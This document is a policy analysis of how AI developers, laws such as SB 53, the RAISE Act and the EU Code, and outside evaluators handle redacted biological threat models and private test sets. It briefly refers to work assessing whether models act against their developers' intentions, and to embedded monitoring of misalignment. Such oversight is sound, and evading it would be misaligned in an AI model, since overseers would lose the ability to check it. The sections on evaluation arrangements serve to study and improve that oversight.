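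When results are sensitive, NIST advises organisations to weigh the scientific value of each measurement against what it reveals, including what someone could do by combining it with other information, and to compare an ability's beneficial uses with its harmful ones. It also notes that export controls and federal rules on dual-use research may legally restrict what organisations can communicate.

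Many developers will have little to hold back. NIST considers detailed threat profiles necessary mainly when a model might extend what malicious actors can do beyond the current frontier. For other models, simpler methods such as comparison with an existing model are usually enough. A few companies are therefore likely to hold the most hazardous documents, and their models are also the ones that most need outside scrutiny.

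### Guarding what stays private

NIST's lists cover who might see the withheld material but not how to guard it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to call for proper cybersecurity standards for both the material and any platform for sharing it.

The centre left open which standards would be appropriate. The measures companies use to protect model weights, which NIST's draft already covers, are an obvious starting point but may not work well for threat profiles. A large model's weights are such big files that copying them is slow and may trigger an alarm, whereas a threat profile may run to a few pages, which somebody can photograph or remember.

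### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A developer's safety framework is its standing policy on dangerous capabilities. A system card reports how a particular model did in tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which periodically assess its models together.

The frameworks are similar to NIST's left-hand column. The actor descriptions that Zhang compared, including OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, are broad categories rather than scenarios.

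Frameworks have been vaguer about safeguards. In an issue brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum noted that all its member companies had described general measures, such as training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what users ask. The frameworks did not specify which of these measures apply to biological risks, or how. Unless a company marks its redactions, an outsider can't tell whether it left this out for security or hadn't decided.

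Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, goes into much more detail on at least one threat. For the risk that Anthropic's own models act against their developers' intentions, it sets out eight numbered claims, argues for each and lists the limitations, so a reader who disagrees can say which claim fails. The same openness is harder in biology. A company could publish the claim that a particular barrier would still stop a novice, but the evidence for it may amount to a survey of the barrier's weak points.

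The report lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to Anthropic's safety framework since the previous risk report. Written company policy therefore determines how much is redacted, and Anthropic can revise that policy between reports. The report identifies one system only as "Model 2", presumably because Anthropic had not released it.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's redacted report disclosed a long lapse in the company's biological safeguards and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. This is weak evidence that Anthropic does not redact to protect its reputation. The lapse was an obvious thing to hide, but readers see only the embarrassing facts that the company chose to leave in.

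In its September report on the five cases, Anthropic said it was withholding names and agents, so readers could take the omissions into account.

### Private test sets

Developers and evaluators keep some biological test questions private for two reasons. First, a question about a difficult step is hazardous even without the answer, because it shows where experts think the difficulty lies. Second, if the questions and answers are online, the next model may train on them (contamination), and its score will then rise without any gain in ability. The EU Code of Practice, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that a model evaluation is valid.

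Evaluators can publish a test they kept private only to prevent contamination once they stop using it, but hazardous questions should stay private because they are still hazardous after the test is no longer in use.

Developers publish the questions from some tests but not others. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, is public because its makers removed sensitive items first. The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outscored most specialists, were not posted online when the results were published in 2025. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific made a set of questions on practical laboratory problems, which OpenAI's 2024 card for its o1 model described as unpublished.

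If each developer has its own private test set, outsiders cannot compare the scores. Two companies may both report 60 percent on "laboratory troubleshooting" when one set is far harder than the other. The EU Code partly addresses this by having developers that sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Five samples are enough to show what kind of question a test contains, but not to check the result. If a model gave a worrying answer to one question in ten, there would be a 59 percent chance that five random samples included no worrying answers.

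### What governments and other companies receive

NIST expects developers and government agencies to share information about biological threats with each other. A developer that works closely with an agency may therefore have a better threat model but less freedom to publish it, because some of the information in it came from the government.

Developers can also share information with other organisations that could help stop an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of AI companies sharing what they learn about misuse with firms that make DNA to order, so that those firms can improve their checks. The Forum presents this as one of many safeguards developers could adopt, not as a record of what its members do. Such a warning can be narrow, because the DNA supplier needs to know what to look for but not how the developer ranks the misuse scenario against others.

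### Redaction under California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer of frontier models must publish its safety framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these summaries in a system card.

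The developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redactions in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The description of a redaction matters because readers can't otherwise tell whether a passage was removed for public safety or to keep a secret from a rival. But the developer has to give it only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction." Some exception is reasonable, since a label such as "the scenario we consider easiest" would itself be a hint. But this one also lets the developer decide how little to say. A label like "risk estimates for individual scenarios, removed for public safety" would be informative without revealing anything sensitive.

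A bigger weakness is that the law requires only summaries of the assessments. The duties to explain and to retain apply when a developer redacts information in a document. A developer that leaves a detail out of the summary seems to have redacted nothing, so it would not have to tell readers that the detail exists. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits this somewhat, because a summary can mislead by what it omits. But the ban does not cover statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

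Developers must give some information to the state but not to the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Officials may pass these incident reports to other parts of government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

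### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's, but amendments brought the two close together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

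The redaction clause in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost word for word the same as California's, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period. One difference is that New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. How much "in detail" adds will be unclear until the new office or a court interprets it.

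The *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that, before the act was amended, a developer had to give the state attorney general and the homeland security division access to the unredacted safety protocol on request. The new redaction clause contains no such right. The original act also required developers to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The new clause requires five years in total and doesn't specify when they begin. If they begin on publication, the developer of a model used for seven years could discard the only full record of why it thought the model safe while the model was still in use.

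In New York, developers will submit their summaries of internal risk through a confidential channel, and the office must restrict them to authorised staff and guard them against intrusion. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted similar protections from NIST. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

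Much of the risk described earlier falls outside these duties. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For biology, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon, so an accident caused by a careless student following bad advice will rarely count. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. It is unclear whether that exclusion covers scattered public facts that a model has assembled.

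### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, as CSET notes, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The AI Act rules that the code covers took effect in August 2025, and enforcement could begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

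A company that signs this chapter writes a Model Report for each model. The report must include the results of the company's "risk modelling", the Code's term for threat modelling, its risk estimates, and all evaluation results relevant to them. The Code's specified risks include biological accidents as well as attacks, so they cover much of what NIST and the New York definition leave out.

The AI Office receives this report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report. Companies must also keep detailed documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years.

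The public gets much less. Companies promise to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require them to mark or explain the removals. They need not publish a summary for a model that, by the Code's definition, is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the summaries are a significant improvement on existing practice, but that companies would ideally publish full reports with only the dangerous information redacted.

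| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The framework, and a summary of the risk assessments for each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Protecting safeguards and commercial information |
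| Explanation of removals | Character and justification, where safe to give | The same | None required |
| Who automatically gets the full version | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office |
| How long the developer keeps it | Five years | Five years | At least ten years for detailed documentation |

Under California's rules, readers may learn that something has been withheld, but no official has necessarily seen it. European officials have seen the withheld material, though the public may not know that it exists. A developer that already sends a full report to the AI Office could combine the two approaches with almost no extra effort by labeling the gaps in its public summary.

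### Tiered access at *Science*

Withholding details is harder for journals, because a scientific paper should contain enough for other people to repeat the work. In October 2025 *Science* published a study of DNA synthesis screening, the checks that suppliers make on orders, with some of its data and methods available only to approved researchers. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who worked on the study, describes the arrangement in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

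The project began in late 2023. According to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a White House biosecurity official told the researchers at a workshop that they probably shouldn't distribute their paper. The researchers worked confidentially with partners for ten months and delayed publication until protective measures were widely used. *Science* at first rejected the manuscript as too vague to reproduce, because the researchers had removed so much for safety.

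Government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed about what to do when the researchers consulted them. Some wanted full publication so that others could build on the work, and others wanted restraint. The solution was to sort the data and code into tiers by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the most sensitive software, and to put an outside body in charge. That body is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. A request goes through these steps:

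1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. If the committee approves, the applicant signs a usage agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS releases the material.

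The material can become public when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can no longer run the programme. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for it indefinitely.

In the bird flu dispute, no agency would take on the work of sharing the redacted details. This time the researchers found a custodian and paid for it themselves before publication. Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

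Horvitz's account dates from the launch, so it cannot show how well the system works in practice. Useful evidence would include how many requests IBBIS approves and whether it treats scientists at little-known institutes as fairly as those at famous universities. The promise of non-disclosure could also hinder criticism, because someone who repeats the study and finds a mistake may be unable to publish the evidence unless the agreement or the committee allows an exception.

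*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes similar tiers for biological AI models. It covers how to grade a tool's risk, what makes a user legitimate and how to verify that. NTI argues that controlled access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. The provider of an online tool can monitor approved users and withdraw their access later, whereas IBBIS cannot take back a file that somebody has already read.

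### Who may see what

The table combines NIST's advice with the rules and arrangements in this section. A developer may choose to share more than the table shows.

| Kind of information | The public | Governments | Approved outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method, broad actor categories, factors for choosing scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of a risk assessment | In summary | In full for the EU's AI Office; California and New York require only the public summary | By agreement with the developer |
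| Detailed scenarios, their risk estimates, new routes to harm and agent-specific details | NIST advises care | The AI Office, as part of the Model Report; US agencies if the developer consults them | A limited group that the developer chooses |
| Biological test questions | Some sets, after the removal of sensitive items | Samples for the AI Office | Evaluators, by agreement |
| Risk from a developer's internal use of its models | No summary required by the two states | Summaries for state offices, normally every three months | By agreement with the developer |
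| Reports of individual safety incidents | Exempt from public records law in New York | State offices, which may pass them on | No general right |
| Restricted data and code from the *Science* study | No | By application to IBBIS | Researchers whom IBBIS approves and who sign an agreement |

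## How can outsiders check a threat model they cannot read?

Outsiders can check some of a withheld threat model against what its developer has published. For the rest, they depend on someone who has read the full version and is free to criticise it. In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies promised or gave outside evaluators much deeper access than before. Most of that access concerns other dangers, such as models that act against their developers' intentions, and little of it clearly extends to biology.

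### What secrecy costs

Mistakes last longer when few people can look for them. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the chemical and biological risk from its models as very low. Its analysis had left out the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers, and the biological filters were not running there. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had this access, and that in August Anthropic corrected the February rating to low. The company found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that it probably had more gaps of this kind than it had thought. An outsider who could read the full list of users the threat model covered might have asked about contractors, but someone who saw only the rating had no reason to.

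Secrecy also makes companies hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that, except for the public benchmarks, companies publish too little detail about their biological tests to tell what the results mean. Risk ratings are even harder to compare, because companies assume different actors and baselines. A legislator who relies on those ratings is trusting the companies' judgement as well as their honesty.

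A developer may also redact something because it is embarrassing. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft with internal documents. The model wrote that the company had removed all trace of one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, and that it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair. Such an objection would be harder to make in biology, because almost any redaction has a plausible safety reason.

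### How many readers are enough?

More readers catch more mistakes but also make a leak more likely. Suppose again that each reader independently has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the full document, and a 50 percent chance of spotting a particular mistake in it.

| Readers | Chance that at least one spots the mistake | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 3% |
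| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 39% |

With these invented figures, the first three readers provide most of the benefit and the last forty add almost nothing but risk. Real reviewers' knowledge overlaps, so a fourth virologist may add nothing new even when a first terrorism specialist would add a lot. This favours a small group with varied expertise.

Giving a few outsiders access may also add little to the number of people who already have it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) says that its technical employees in general could read all the redacted text, as could METR. A biological threat model may well have fewer readers inside the company, in which case each outsider would increase the total by a larger proportion.

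### Checks that need no private access

*Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon. The reviewers used only public evidence and agreed with the finding, but they noted that only three experts had given feedback on one part of the chemical assessment. They also estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one automated test, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They could make these criticisms because Anthropic had published the number of experts, the time limit for people and the model's computing budget, which all seem unlikely to help an attacker.

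Outsiders can also test a model after its release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that the nonprofit now regularly gives to models from ten developers to see which prompts they refuse. Between early October and early November, most results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. A company's published description of its safeguards can therefore go out of date within weeks.

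These methods can expose a weak test or a changed safeguard, but they can't show which scenarios are missing from a private list.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an approach in which evaluators examine evidence that the company cannot publish, then publish their own conclusions and reasoning. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what the six METR employees publish. It can still require some redactions (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

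Anthropic used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

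Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto an entire review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under those terms, and the company redacted nothing from it, probably because the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, since evaluators who see more will usually have more to leave out.

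METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the whole report, which also covers biological weapons, but its published reviews deal with automated research and misalignment and do not assess the biology.

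### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the subjects of these agreements as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the four announced projects covers biological threat models.

The terms would still matter if OpenAI extended them to biology. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets them out in useful detail:

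- Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models and some internal records.
- OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.
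- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

The fourth term would be a serious limit in biology, since a company might keep a model internal because it was too dangerous to release.

Apollo Research has six people working for four months. Conversations with OpenAI's employees are a particular difficulty because Apollo says it can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

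Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's promise.

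### The evaluator that does cover biology

SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, assesses AI models' biological abilities and safeguards before the models are released. Models it has recently assessed include OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its published rules, it asks for versions without safety filters, tells readers which versions it received, and publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate.

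Those rules sensibly divide the power to redact. A developer can identify confidential business information for removal but has no authority to conceal a poor result. SecureBio decides what is too hazardous to print, based on a set of prompts that models should refuse or on advice from people in universities, civil society and governments. A company that follows the rules therefore cannot, on its own, remove an embarrassing result by calling it a biological hazard. SecureBio also states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

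Testing a model doesn't check the developer's assumptions about actors or attempt rates. SecureBio has gone beyond testing at least once, in its report on a recent Anthropic risk report. *Review of the CB risk determination* cites SecureBio's report as an example of what an outsider can do with the private data and answers to follow-up questions. It seems to be the closest anyone has come to a published outside check of a developer's biological threat model.

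Anthropic disclosed no such review for Mythos 5.1, although it gave outsiders a near-final version to assess other risks. In October, Anthropic named SecureBio, which specializes in biology, as one of its evaluators. SecureBio and the other evaluators get less access than METR, a generalist, and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but Constantin notes that it had not.

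### Government evaluators

CAISI, the American centre whose remit includes biosecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute have had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with deep expertise in intelligence analysis and threat modelling. An official with a security clearance could compare a developer's assumptions about hostile actors with secret intelligence. It is less clear how many of these evaluators hold clearances, or whether they read developers' full threat models or only test the systems.

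This kind of check is less useful to the public, because an official who relied on secret intelligence cannot explain the comparison. It also depends on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation. A government's own analysis needs outside readers too, as a committee showed when it criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment. The committee published its objections to the method, so readers could judge them without seeing the sensitive data.

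### The auditors promised to the White House

In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which pledges them to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

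Nothing announced so far seems to require an auditor to look at biology. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord. If an alignment programme is enough to meet those commitments, a company could keep them without showing its biological threat model to anyone. Even an auditor who asked for the document might check only that the right people had approved it.

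It is also unsettled who should pay outside evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models and safeguards, but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs but accepts no funding that depends on the result. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

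| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Who publishes | What the developer can block | Biological threat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | METR | Some details, but not a whole report | Not assessed in the published reviews |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, data and records | Each assessor | Confidential details and, for Transluce, results on internal-only models | Outside the announced projects |
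| SecureBio | Models before release, and private data in at least one review | SecureBio | Confidential business information | Partly covered |
| CAISSI and the UK institute | Models at various stages | No general duty to publish | Access, since cooperation is voluntary | Probably covered in part |
| Auditors for the White House | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | No known requirement |

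### Was GovAI right to publish its estimates?

Righetti's report for GovAI is a test of partial publication because it made public the kind of scenario estimates that NIST suggests sharing with a limited group.

Publication let readers test the calculation's assumptions separately, for example by removing the assumption that AI makes people more willing to attack. They can also find errors such as the mislabelled row. Eleven people had reviewed a draft, though Righetti may have added the label after they read it. With only private review, the error might have remained indefinitely.

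The case against publication is that the estimates might help or encourage an attacker. The high average death toll could attract someone who wants to cause mass harm, and separate figures for each stage show where most attempts would fail. Publication also sets an example for other institutes. If ten institutes each published one scenario using the same formula, anyone could rank the results, even though no single institute had chosen to release a ranking.

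The danger looks small for this report. It covers one scenario, and its inputs describe populations, rates and consequences rather than methods. Many of them are also discouraging, such as the baseline estimate that 99 percent of STEM graduates could not do the laboratory work. Righetti presents the work as a method whose assumptions need better evidence and more expert discussion, and it would be hard for other experts to refine those assumptions without seeing them.

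Publishing the method with ranges instead of central estimates would have hidden little. Righetti's range for the attempt rate among STEM graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 per million people a year. Multiplying the two ends together and taking the square root gives 0.03, which is exactly the central estimate. The same calculation recovers the central estimate, at least roughly, for any input whose uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

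Broader bands would have hidden more but removed much of the benefit. If the report had placed every percentage in a band covering a factor of ten, the baseline risk would have fallen between 0.1 and 1 percent a year and the AI scenario between 1 and 10 percent, so the increase could have been anything from almost nothing to a hundredfold. For PhD biologists, the right reading of the mislabelled row (67 percent) would have shared a band with the wrong one (33 percent), and nobody could have worked out whether the error mattered.

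Publishing the figures was therefore reasonable, though publishing a table of twenty scenarios would be much harder to defend. For a more sensitive scenario, an author could publish the inputs about population, attempt rates and deaths, and show the inputs about ability only to reviewers. The author would also have to give the total as a broad range, because readers could use an exact total to calculate the missing input.

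### What a public summary must contain

A public summary should let readers identify where the threat model might be wrong, even if they cannot check every part of it. In comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI recommended that developers state what they will share, with whom, and what they will withhold. The table applies this to the earlier e-mail fraud example, with invented details.

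| Part of the summary | What readers need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The harms, AI models and dates it covers, and what it excludes | E-mail fraud against private customers, using the writing program released in May. Telephone fraud and honest mistakes are out of scope. |
| Actors | Broad types, including any that the analysts left out | Gangs of up to ten people. The analysts did not consider state-backed groups or bank employees. |
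| Sources of evidence | The kind and amount of evidence for each main claim | A trial of message-writing with 80 people, and police records of past attempts. Nobody tested how gangs move the money. |
| Uncertainty | A range, and the assumption that contributes most to it | Between 50 and 2,000 extra victims a year, mainly because the number of gangs is unknown. |
| Omissions | What is missing, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it | Estimates for individual banks, because they would identify the easiest target. The conclusion does not depend on them. |

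The exclusions matter as much as the rest, because a list of the users covered might have revealed that Anthropic's February report left out contractors. Without a range, readers also couldn't tell whether a low risk rating was based on strong evidence or a guess.

Some of this is already current practice. The chapter on known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report has separate parts on the threat model, the AI models concerned, their abilities and the safeguards. The threat model part is about two pages long, which is enough to cover the scope, the actors and the main sources of uncertainty without detailed scenarios.

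Developers need to give a specific reason for each passage they omit. Anthropic gave two general reasons for the redactions in its 2025 pilot report, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and asked METR and an internal team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's later table of what it could and could not discuss is closer to what readers need, because it connects the missing evidence to the conclusions. If the reason for an omission would itself reveal too much, the developer can name an outside reader who has seen the passage and let that reader state publicly whether the omission is justified and whether the conclusion holds without the passage.
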